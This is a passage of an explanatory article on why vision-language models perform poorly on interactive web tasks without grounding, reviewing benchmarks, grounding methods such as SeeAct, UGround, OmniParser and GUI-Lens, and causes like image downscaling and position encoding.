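# Why general vision-language models do poorly on interactive web tasks without grounding

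## What must a model do to complete a task on a website?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about documents. A web agent uses a model to control a browser. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it reaches the goal or stops trying.

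To operate a web page, a model needs a skill that describing the page doesn't require. This skill is called grounding, and it means turning an intended action ("press the search button") into the exact element or screen position to act on. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, and found that it often wrote a sensible next step but failed to match it to the right control on the page. The finding applies to models from 2023 and early 2024. Some general models have since learned grounding in training and many have not, so any claim about what vision-language models can do on the web needs a date and a model's name.

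### The agent loop

One of the example tasks in that study is "Rent a truck with the lowest rate", on a car rental site. An agent works on it in a loop. It receives a view of the current page, the model writes the next action, software performs that action in the browser, and the agent receives a view of the resulting page. The agent might type a pick-up town and a date, press the "Find Your Truck" button, compare the rates on the results page and select the cheapest. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop with much newer models, and its loop ends when the agent judges the task complete or reaches a limit of fifteen steps.

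For each action on a website, a model must specify three things, which Zheng and colleagues write as a triple (e, o, v): the element to act on, the operation, and any value the operation requires. Pressing a button is (the "Find Your Truck" button, click, none), and entering a date is (the date field, type, "12/10/2023"). GPT-4V described its actions in words, which a browser cannot execute. Simple text parsing recovered the operation and the value from these descriptions reasonably well, but finding the element was hard because a page may hold hundreds of candidates.

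Researchers call the rule by which an agent chooses its actions a policy, written π:

a_t = π(s_t, T, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The action at step t depends on what the agent currently receives from the page (s_t), on the task (T) and on the actions it has already taken. The earlier actions are in the formula because no single view of a website reveals everything that matters. Modern sites generate content in response to what the user does, so Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, argue that an agent must treat each site as partially observable. The truck company's rates for Saturday stay on its server until somebody asks for them. A cheaper truck may sit below the visible part of the page. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, make the distinction explicit by separating the underlying state of the site, which the agent never receives, from the observation, which it does. (In those terms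 the s_t above is an observation.)

Remembering earlier pages helps agents, though the gain varies a good deal. Enomoto and colleagues tested agents with and without the previous four page views on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks in ServiceNow's web software. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 28.5% to 39.4%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort improved less, from 55.8% to 58.8%.

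### Three views of a page

An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as the DOM or as an accessibility tree. The browser builds the DOM, a tree of elements, attributes and text, from the page's HTML. It then derives the accessibility tree from the DOM as a simplified version for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree* reference page lists four properties for each entry: a name, a description, a role (such as button or list) and a state (such as checked or collapsed).

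The views differ greatly in size, measured in tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. Across the training pages in the study by Zheng and colleagues, a page averaged 128,827 tokens as HTML and 4,240 as an image, or about 30 to 1. The gap is wider for their example page, which has 423 elements and takes 186,490 tokens as HTML and 1,445 as an image, or about 129 to 1. The accessibility tree is compact too. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who runs a company that makes a browser agent, shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML and two entries in the tree.

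Each view also leaves things out. A screenshot omits whatever is off-screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent relying on screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button that an agent reading the DOM already has. A screenshot also contains no element names or identifiers, so the model has to work out positions from pixels. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes precise location as a common weakness of image-based agents. It is especially hard in calendar widgets like Vardanyan's examples, where each day is a cell only 24 pixels across.

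The DOM, by contrast, contains most of a page's text and structure but not what its pictures depict. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their interface on a canvas, whose contents appear in neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree, so only a screenshot shows them.

How much an accessibility tree contains depends partly on the site's developers. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* says that developers must supply names for controls and images themselves. If they don't, the agent may get a button with no label. The tree can also omit layout information. If it does not record that a dialog covers part of the page, the agent may try to click something underneath it. Agent software can then discard more information. *Region4Web* (2026) reports that the widely used BrowserGym toolkit removes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, which collapses grouped items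 into one flat list. On a page listing several trucks, that could make it harder to tell which price belongs to which truck.

No single way of representing a page works best for every model. When Enomoto and colleagues replaced the accessibility tree with full HTML, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from completing 52.4% of WorkArena tasks to 67.0%, and GPT-5.1 (high effort) improved from 55.8% to 73.3%, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 45.0% to 39.8%. The HTML included styling information about which elements lie on top of others, and the stronger models seem to have used it. All of these agents picked elements by identifier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they can point to a spot on a screen. Many systems need that ability because they have only the screen to work from. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web software, uses screenshots alone for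 its main results because not every application exposes clean structured data.

### Grounding, interface knowledge and planning

An agent can fail the truck task in quite different ways, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Grounding fails when the model chooses the right action but the wrong element to act on. In one set-up that Zheng and colleagues tried, software drew numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot, and GPT-4V had to answer with a number. It sometimes described the correct element but gave the number of the one next to it.

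Interface knowledge means knowing how controls behave. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) contains 910 tasks on self-hosted shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. One task was to put South Korea's country code in front of the phone number in an account profile. A GPT-4V agent found the right field and typed the full new number, but it didn't clear the old number first, so the new text was added after it. The agent repeated the attempt until it ran out of steps.

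Planning covers choosing the order of steps, keeping track of progress and knowing when to stop. In another shopping task from the same benchmark, a GPT-4V agent had to buy the item with a banana theme. It put the correct item in the cart and began to check out, but then concluded that the item did not fit the description and stopped.

Many failures are hard to sort this way. Koh and colleagues also describe an agent that identified the right chocolate bars but gave up because the "add to cart" button was slightly below the visible area. The model may not have considered that pages continue past the edge of the screen, or it may have abandoned a workable plan too soon. Any breakdown of failures by cause depends partly on the judgement of whoever sorts them.

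### Describing a page and acting on it

To act on a website, a model must choose one specific element on the page, and a wrong choice changes the page from which the next step starts. Captioning and question answering start from the same screenshot but require less precision. For example, "A search form with a green button" is a correct caption even if the model can't locate the button to within 200 pixels.

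*WebMMU* (2025) uses one collection of real website screenshots to test both general comprehension, such as how many brand logos a section contains, and knowledge of what to do on the page ("How can I save this drill?"). Many questions of the second type require the position of a control. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The English results for five models were as follows.

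| Model | Comprehension (%) | Action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 44.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.8 | 37.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 42.3 | 0.5 |

The gap is striking for o1, which had the best comprehension score of the models tested. But I don't think the near-zero figures reflect inability alone.

The near-zero scores probably understate what the models can do, because UI-TARS-7B, which was trained specifically to operate interfaces, scored lowest of the five. Part of the gap may come from the format the test required for positions.

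### Two recurring tests, and two ways of scoring

Mind2Web, which Deng and colleagues released in 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Crowd workers proposed the tasks and then carried them out in a browser while software recorded each action and saved each page. A task takes 7.3 actions on average, and a page holds 1,135 elements. The test tasks fall into three splits:

- **New tasks:** 252 tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.
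- **New websites:** 177 tasks on unfamiliar sites in familiar domains, such as travel or shopping.
- **New domains:** 912 tasks in two areas, information and services, that the training data leaves out entirely.

The new-task split is the least demanding, and *AdaptAgent* (2024) found that some of its tasks are very similar to tasks in the training set. Screenshot-based studies usually use a smaller, cleaned version of the dataset.

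*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding alone, using professional desktop software rather than web pages. It contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own high-resolution screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. The model receives an instruction and its screenshot and must give a click position, which is correct if it falls inside the box that an expert user drew around the target. Targets fill 0.07% of the screen on average, which on a 2560 × 1440 display is a square about 51 pixels wide. The model doesn't have to plan or take a series of actions, so a high score shows only that it can find a control it has been told to find.

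The original Mind2Web is an offline evaluation that compares the model's next action with the one recorded on a saved page. Step success is the share of actions for which both the element and the operation are right. Task success requires every step to be right, so it can be much lower. In the original study, the model with the best step success, a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks and completed 5.2% of the tasks.

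Offline scoring is easy to run and repeat, but it penalizes any route other than the recorded one. A user can enter either the date or the town first, but only one order matches the recording. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a reason why offline step scores are poor predictors of success on live websites. The effect can be large. On the same 90 tasks, one of the GPT-4V agents that Zheng and colleagues built completed 3.3% by offline scoring and 37.8% on live websites. Recordings also go out of date; *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions.

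Interactive evaluation lets the agent act on a working site and checks whether it completed the task. VisualWebArena does this on self-hosted sites, where a program can inspect the final page or the latest order. Live websites are more varied, but *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that they keep changing, which makes automatic checking difficult. A live test can also be too easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, a popular live benchmark. Their replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the same agent solved 22% of the tasks it tried.

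### General and specialised models

A general model is a VLM built for many uses. A specialised graphical user interface (GUI) model has been fine-tuned mainly to locate controls or operate interfaces. In ScreenSpot-Pro, published in January 2025, Li and colleagues contrasted "expert" models such as OS-Atlas and UGround with a "generalist", Qwen2-VL. The best score for any single model was 18.9%, from the specialised OS-Atlas-7B.

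The distinction between general and specialised models soon became less clear. By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) had reported a baseline of 26.8% on the same test for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of similar size, although a system built on a specialised model reached 52.8%. The WebMMU table shows an even sharper rise between two generations of one general family. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.0% on action questions and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 37.1%, while comprehension rose by less than nine points.

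Developers of general models had begun to include interface data in training. Yang and colleagues' survey of training methods lists GLM-4.1-V, a general VLM, beside the specialised models because its developers also trained it to find controls and navigate interfaces. "General" describes the range of uses a model is meant for, so a general model may or may not have been trained to operate interfaces.

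## How much better does a general model do when grounding is supplied?

One way to measure how much poor grounding hurts an agent's performance is to have a person do the grounding instead. Zheng and colleagues tried this in January 2024 with a system called SeeAct. GPT-4V wrote the next step for tasks from Mind2Web, and the researchers turned the written step into a browser action in four ways. Three were automatic. In the fourth, called oracle grounding, a person read the step and identified the action it described. This gives a rough idea of how good the model's plans are without grounding errors.

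### Four ways to ground the same step

Every version of SeeAct begins in much the same way, by giving GPT-4V the task, a list of its previous actions and a screenshot, but no HTML. The model is prompted to identify the current page, review its previous actions, study the screenshot and describe one next action, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button.

In grounding by element attributes, GPT-4V also has to output the target's type (button, text box, select box or link) and the exact text on it. Software then searches the DOM for matching elements. If it finds one, it uses that element, and if it finds several, GPT-4V chooses among them.

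Grounding by textual choices makes finding the target element a multiple-choice question. A small ranking model from the original Mind2Web study selects the 50 page elements that seem most relevant to the task. Software presents these to GPT-4V as HTML snippets in groups of 17. GPT-4V outputs the letter of its target or indicates that none of the options fits.

Grounding by image annotation uses the same ranking model but marks the candidates on the image. Software draws a red box around each one and adds a white number on a black background at the box's bottom-left corner. GPT-4V outputs the number of its target, or "NA" if the target has no box.

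The table gives step success on 30 tasks from each of the three Mind2Web splits.

| Grounding method | New tasks (%) | New websites (%) | New domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Image annotation | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Textual choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Oracle (a person) | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Averaged over the splits, GPT-4V got 37.9% of steps right with textual choices, the best automatic grounding method, and 63.0% with the oracle, where a person did only the grounding. Human grounding therefore removed about two-fifths of the step errors.

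The attribute search did badly because many elements have no text, or have their text in a neighbouring element. Textual choices avoid some of these problems, but they can't distinguish between duplicate elements. Zheng and colleagues show a page with several "Schedule" buttons whose HTML is identical, and in such cases GPT-4V tends to pick the first one in the list.

### Numbered boxes on photographs and on web pages

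The low scores for image annotation were surprising, because a very similar method had just worked extremely well on photographs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, used segmentation software to divide a photograph into regions and then put a number on each region. Their placement algorithm starts with the smallest region. From each larger region it removes whatever the smaller ones cover, and it puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what is left. When GPT-4V had to give coordinates for an object described in a phrase, it was right 25.7% of the time. When it could answer with a number, it was right 86.4% of the time. (The sample was small, at 177 objects in 100 images.)

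Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, wrote 112 simple instructions for web, desktop and mobile screenshots and asked GPT-4V for the number of the right box. Its accuracy was 91.3% on screens with fewer than 10 boxes, 69.2% with 10 to 40, and 62.0% with more than 40. When they added a written list of what each box contained, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 93.8% overall, and from 62.0% to 90.0% on the most crowded screens. They argue that GPT-4V struggled without the list because it had to work out what every icon meant and choose an action in the same pass.

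Zheng and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong number. In 46, it recognised the target inside its box but gave the number of another box. In the other 54, the target had no box or label, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered "NA".

The software that chose what to mark was partly responsible for those 54 failures. It had left the target out of the options, so the step would have failed even if the model had correctly answered "NA". Changing the style of the marks didn't help much. In a separate test, numbers at the bottom left gave 24.3% step success, and five other arrangements of numbers and letters gave between 17.2% and 22.4%.

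### The same comparison on live websites

Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live sites, with a person judging whether each was complete. GPT-4V finished 37.8% of them with textual choices and 51.1% with oracle grounding. Text-only GPT-4, which chose from a list of HTML elements without a screenshot, finished 13.3%.

The oracle's advantage was larger on longer tasks, which may be because differences in accuracy per step compound. Suppose one agent gets 95% of its steps right, another gets 90%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a three-step task they succeed 86% and 73% of the time, a gap of 13 points. On a ten-step task they succeed 60% and 35% of the time, a gap of 25 points. The effect should be weaker in practice because real agents can sometimes recover from a wrong click. The evidence for it is also limited, because only 18 of the 90 tasks needed ten or more actions.

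### Reasons to discount the gap

The samples were small. When Zheng and colleagues ran textual choices on the full test sets, step success was 40.2% on new tasks, 32.4% on new websites and 36.8% on new domains. The new-domain figure is five points below the result on 30 tasks. An error of that size would not erase a step-level gap of 20 to 32 points, but the live result, 46 completed tasks against 34, is less certain. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 28 points. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow it.

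The two conditions differed in more than grounding. With textual choices, GPT-4V could select only from the ranking model's top 50 elements, while the person acting as oracle was not limited to those. In the live oracle runs, the model worked from the part of the page in view and could ask to scroll. The researchers closed pop-up advertisements by hand, which made the live test easier than ordinary browsing.

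Even with a person doing the grounding, GPT-4V failed 44 of the 90 live tasks. It failed 56 with textual choices, so oracle grounding reduced the number of failures by 12, or about a fifth. Offline, it removed a much larger share of step errors, two-fifths. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent on a live site can notice a wrong click and try again, as Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4V do. Poor grounding was the largest known cause of wrong steps for the GPT-4V of early 2024, but most of the failed tasks needed more than correct grounding to succeed.

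A person who provides oracle grounding may also repair the model's vague plans. If the model writes "click the search button" on a page that has two, a sensible person will pick the one that fits the task. The measured benefit of grounding then includes that repair. Later work with an automatic grounder gives some idea of whether this happened.

### A separate model for grounding

In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with UGround, a second model they trained only to locate things on screens. In the combined system, called SeeAct-V, a general model such as GPT-4o acts as the planner and describes its target, for example the heart button under a particular shirt. UGround receives that description with the screenshot and returns pixel coordinates, and software clicks there. The system needs no HTML or list of candidate elements.

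Supplying grounding greatly improves GPT-4o's results on the web pages in ScreenSpot, an older and easier benchmark than ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-4o alone located 12.2% of the text targets and 7.8% of the icons and widgets. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and UGround located the elements described, the figures were 88.7% and 68.9%.

The gain on Mind2Web was much smaller. Gou and colleagues measured element accuracy, the share of steps on which the agent picks the right element. With GPT-4 as planner, UGround averaged 44.8%, compared with 42.3% for textual choices and 25.6% for numbered marks. UGround used only pixels and still matched textual choices, which rely on page code, but it fell well short of the human oracle's 69.6% average in SeeAct.

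UGround is good at finding the element it is told to find, so the remaining 25 points need another explanation. Gou and colleagues sorted failed cases by hand and found that planning errors were the main cause on every benchmark they checked, including Mind2Web. Usually the planner had described the wrong element, but sometimes its description was too vague for even a human to identify the element. This fits the suspicion that SeeAct's human helpers corrected some planning errors as well as grounding errors, but does not prove it, because the two studies used different samples and possibly different versions of GPT-4.

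Whole-task results on live websites support the same conclusion. On Mind2Web-Live, GPT-4 completed 21.1% of tasks as a text-based agent choosing from HTML elements and 23.1% when it used screenshots and UGround. With the same change, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 22.1% to 19.2%. With a good grounder, these agents no longer needed the page's code, but they were not noticeably more successful.

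### Detecting the controls first

OmniParser, which Lu and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the general model a written inventory of the screen. A detection model finds the icons and buttons, and text-recognition software finds the words. OmniParser merges the two sets of boxes, dropping those that overlap by more than 90%, and a captioning model briefly describes each icon's function. The general model receives the inventory and a screenshot with numbered boxes, then answers with a box number. Because OmniParser builds something like a DOM from pixels, it also works on software that has no DOM.

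With this grounding, GPT-4V's accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 16.2% to 73.0%. On Mind2Web, its step success rate was 39.4% on new tasks, 36.5% on new websites and 42.0% on new domains. These rates are slightly lower than those for textual choices on new tasks and four to five points higher on new websites and domains, although textual choices had access to the page's HTML.

The second version had a more dramatic result on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of high-resolution desktop software. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues, in *OmniParser V2*, announced in February 2025 that it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.8% to 39.6%. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, list the same result as 39.5%, with GPT-4o finding 56.8% of the targets that contained text but only 11.6% of the icons. Most of the help evidently came from reading labels. With a method of this kind, the general model also cannot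 choose a control that the detector has missed.

### Repeated cropping

GUI-Lens, the system that Fu and colleagues built, uses detected controls as hints and leaves the general model free to click anywhere. Its main idea is to let the model look more closely before it commits itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Text-recognition software and a component detector process the screenshot. They produce a list of references, each with an identifier, a label, a box in screen coordinates and a note of whether it is text or a component.
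2. The model receives the instruction, the current view (at first the whole screen) and up to 60 references that overlap that view. It replies with either a region to crop or a request to make the final click.
3. Software draws the proposed region or click on the image and asks the same model, in a separate call, to check it. A region must contain the target, and a click must land on it.
4. If the model accepts a region, software adds a margin of 8% on each side, enlarges the result and returns to step 2. If it accepts a click, software converts the point to screen coordinates. If it rejects either, the search starts again from the whole screen.

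Most models could make up to eight crops and six retries. The conversion in the last step is a simple rescaling. If the crop covers the screen from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁) and the model views it at width W and height H, then a point (u, v) in the crop corresponds to this point on the screen:

x = x₀ + u(x₁ − x₀)/W,  y = y₀ + v(y₁ − y₀)/H

If a crop covers x from 1600 to 2240 and y from 200 to 560, and the model views it at 1920 × 1080, everything in it appears at three times its real size. A click at (960, 300) in the enlarged crop corresponds to (1920, 300) on the screen. A 24-pixel icon appears 72 pixels wide in the crop, and a 15-pixel error there becomes a 5-pixel error on the screen.

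Fu and colleagues tested six general models on ScreenSpot-Pro. In the "direct" condition, each model had to give a click position itself from the full screenshot.

| Model | Direct (%) | With GUI-Lens (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.5 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.3 | 77.5 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.6 | 72.9 | 46.3 |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 45.9 | 78.9 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 24.9 |
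| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 87.9 | 13.1 |

The weaker a model was at direct clicking, the more it gained. Gemma-4-31B received each screenshot at only about 0.65 megapixels, so small controls were barely visible until a crop enlarged them. Icons remained harder than text for every model. With GUI-Lens, even GPT-5.5 found only 77.8% of icons, compared with 94.2% of text targets.

The gains from cropping vary with the type of screen. On OSWorld-G, which uses ordinary 1080p desktop screenshots, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still improved from 54.7% to 82.7%, but MiniMax-M3.1 improved only from 81.8% to 83.3%. Web pages are usually more like these screenshots than like the professional desktop software in ScreenSpot-Pro, with its tiny toolbars, so cropping would probably help less on the web than it did on ScreenSpot-Pro.

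Other zooming methods, which enlarge the area around the model's first guess, gave inconsistent results. AdaZoom-GUI, for example, added 33.8 points for GLM-5.3-Flash but 0.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the first guess is far off, the enlarged view may not contain the target. Early crops in GUI-Lens can be large because they only have to contain the target.

Fu and colleagues removed one part of the procedure at a time on 300 examples to see which parts mattered. Without cropping, GPT-5.5 fell from 88.7% to 78.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 71.7% to 10.0%. The text and component references made a difference of 14 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but only one point for GPT-5.5. The checking step made a difference of six points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about two for GPT-5.5. The loss of cropping doesn't seem to explain all of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fall to 10.0%. That score is well below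 the 26.6% it reached by direct clicking on the full benchmark, so something else in the set-up must have hurt it too, perhaps the required answer format.

Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula for how much a model should gain, using 100 examples from each of eight models:

gain = 0.31(C − D)K + (1 − D)(0.16R + 0.17(1 − b))

D is the share of direct clicks that hit the target. C is the share that land close enough for a window centred on the click, with a quarter of the screen's area, to contain the target. K is how often the model picks out the target from a few enlarged candidates. R is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of reasoning tokens the model writes per call, and b measures image resolution from 0 (coarsest) to 1 (full detail). The first part of the formula covers near misses by a model that recognises the target. The second part covers the remaining misses, and a model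 recovers more of these if it reasons at length or previously received a shrunken image.

For DeepSeek-V4.1, D was 0.22, C and K were both 0.78, R was 2.72 and b was 0.22. The first part comes to about 0.14 and the second to 0.44, which predicts a gain of 58 points, the same as the measured gain. When Fu and colleagues predicted each model's gain from a fit to the other seven, they were off by 3.3 points on average. The exact weights are tentative because reasoning length and resolution vary only from model to model, and there were only eight models.

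The formula predicts almost no gain for a model that already clicks accurately, and Fu and colleagues found none. GPT-6.1-Sol hit 96 of the 100 targets directly and 95 with GUI-Lens, while GPT-6-Luna went from 82 to 80. With cropping, GPT-6.1-Sol hit two small targets it had missed before, but it missed three others because it picked a similar-looking element in the enlarged view, such as an original file when the instruction asked for its copy.

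Cropping also takes extra time, though a light version doesn't add much. With at most two crops and no checking, GPT-5.5 gained 10.3 points and took 1.27 times as long as it did with a single direct click.

### What better grounding adds to whole tasks

Finding one control is only part of a task, so Fu and colleagues also tested GUI-Lens in an agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of complete tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer. They used three of its domains: the Chrome browser, work across several applications, and the operating system. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the actions, GUI-Lens found where to perform them, and the agent had at most 15 steps per task.

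The agent scored 86.8% overall. Pointer Agent, another system that uses Claude Opus 4.7, scored 78.6% on the same domains. In Chrome, the domain most relevant to web tasks, the agent scored 93.5% and Pointer Agent scored 78.2%.

The eight-point lead may overstate what GUI-Lens contributes, since the two agents may also differ in their prompts, memory and error handling. Fu and colleagues took Pointer Agent's scores from a public leaderboard and did not report testing their own agent without GUI-Lens. Still, the pattern resembles the one in SeeAct. The same model gained 24.9 points at finding controls on ScreenSpot-Pro but improved much less on whole tasks.

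### When page code can replace visual grounding

On many websites an agent can act without finding anything by sight. If the accessibility tree lists a button with an identifier, the model can name the identifier and the browser will press that button. SeeAct's best automatic method, textual choices, used the same principle, which still helps some models a great deal.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. It contains 2,910 short web tasks built around 97 kinds of control, such as date pickers and filterable tables. People needed fewer than three actions per task on average, so the tasks required little long-range planning. Each model attempted the same tasks in several conditions. In the three below, it received a screenshot and, depending on the condition, chose an element from the accessibility tree, chose a numbered mark or gave pixel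 coordinates.

| Model | Accessibility tree (%) | Numbered marks (%) | Pixels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 score almost the same when they can choose from the tree, but their scores are 35 points apart without it. The two models seem to understand these controls about equally well, and nearly all of the difference between them is in grounding. The tree and the marks slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score. Numbered marks, which did not work for GPT-4V in 2024, raised GPT-5 mini's score by almost 30 points, perhaps because these test pages are simpler than real ones and perhaps because the model is better at reading marks.

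Page code works as a substitute only when it describes the controls properly, and often it doesn't. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of the top million websites, which found accessibility errors, such as missing labels on form fields, on 95.9% of home pages, with an average of 56.8 per page. *Web$hell* (2026) points out that tools that reduce a page to clean text may strip out the attributes an agent needs to operate buttons and input fields.

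Page code does not describe controls drawn on a canvas, so an agent has to rely on sight to use them. *CUA-Suite* (2026) notes that DOM trees often miss custom-drawn widgets too, and *Region4Web* lists canvas pages and markup without meaningful roles as weak points of its tree-based method. Desktop programs have no DOM.

Other pages have the right elements, but inside iframes or shadow DOMs, which simple agent software doesn't search. An iframe is a page embedded inside another page, and a shadow DOM is a part of the DOM tree that a component keeps separate from the rest. *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents relying on the DOM can fail on both.

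The agent uses both screen positions and the page's structure. To press a button, it first clicks a screen position, which works equally well inside an iframe. If the page doesn't change, it uses the page's structure instead. To fill in a field, it clicks a position and types, then tries to target the element directly, and finally searches for nearby or similarly labelled fields. For a drop-down menu, it first sets the value through code, because a browser's built-in menus often don't respond to clicks at coordinates.

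With Gemini 3 Pro, this agent completed 53.7% of the live tasks in Online-Mind2Web, compared with 30.0% for SeeAct running on GPT-4o. Most of that difference can't be credited to grounding, since the model is newer and the agent also has a checklist, a memory and a planner that looks up guides to each website. In a test on 50 tasks with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, success fell from 48% to 40% when Li and colleagues removed the mixed grounding, and to 36% when they removed the planner instead. These drops of four and six tasks are too small to rank the two parts with confidence, but knowledge of the particular site seems to have mattered at least as much as grounding.

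## Why does a model that recognises a button click in the wrong place?

When an agent can't rely on page code, the model has to turn something it recognises in a screenshot into a position on the screen. Software shrinks the screenshot, and the model divides it into patches, attaches a position signal to each, and writes a pair of coordinates as text. Each step can lose precision. Researchers have proposed more causes than they have tested, and some plausible ones turned out to matter very little.

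### From pixels to patches

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the usual design of these models. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. A connector converts these tokens into a form the language model accepts, and in some models it merges several tokens into one. Larger images produce more tokens and take more computation to process, so many systems shrink big screenshots first.

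Suppose software shrinks a screenshot to a third of its width, from 3840 pixels to 1280. A 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide, which is smaller than one 14-pixel patch. If the model misses the icon's centre by one patch, the click lands 42 pixels from the centre on the real screen, or 30 pixels beyond the icon's edge.

A model that could click only on the centre of a patch would often miss the icon, even if it chose the patch containing the icon's centre, because icons rarely sit in the middle of a patch. In the table, the icon's position relative to the grid is assumed to be random.

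| Patch width (pixels) | Width on the real screen (pixels) | Chance that the patch's centre falls on the icon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 | 33% |
| 16 | 48 | 25% |
| 32 | 96 | 6% |

For the 14-pixel patch, the chance of hitting the icon is 8/14 horizontally and 8/14 vertically, or about 33% overall. Real models can do better because a visual token may contain some information about where things lie inside its patch. But the token also has to encode whatever surrounds the icon, which is only 8 pixels wide by then.

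Lost resolution has some of the clearest experimental support of all the proposed causes. In *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained grounding models at Microsoft that read a screenshot as a set of tiles. When they raised the maximum number of tiles from 6 to 15, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro's high-resolution desktop screenshots rose from 14.6% to 27.7%. On the web pages of ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, it rose only from 81.1% to 82.6%. In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 27.6% to 41.0% without changing the model, by enlarging part of the screenshot when its answers were uncertain. GUI-Lens's gains from cropping fit the same explanation.

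However, some of the difficulty with small targets comes from too little training on them. Zhang and colleagues shrank their training screenshots by random amounts and pasted them onto a blank canvas, so that the model trained on many tiny controls. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 24.8% to 32.8%, although the level of detail in the test images was unchanged. Accuracy on web pages again rose only slightly, from 84.7% to 85.1%.

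The order of the screenshot and the instruction also matters. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the screenshot comes first, the model processes every patch without information about what to find. Putting the instruction first raised the six-tile model's score from 14.6% to 18.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 81.1% to 83.1% on web pages. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order but inferred this explanation for it.

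### How the model knows where a patch was

The language model receives the patches as a sequence, so it needs a signal that records where each one was in the picture. Many models use rotary position encoding. This method takes pairs of numbers inside the model's attention calculation and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position m, pair j rotates by the angle mθ_j, where

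θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

Here b is a fixed constant and d is the number of dimensions. Pairs rotate more slowly as j increases, so those with a small j help to tell neighbouring positions apart, and those with a large j help to tell distant regions apart.

An image has rows and columns, so Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL divide the pairs among time (for video), height and width. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, noticed that these models assign the pairs in consecutive blocks, with the fast pairs going to time, the middle ones to height and the slow ones to width. In principle, giving width the slow pairs should make it hard to tell one column from the next.

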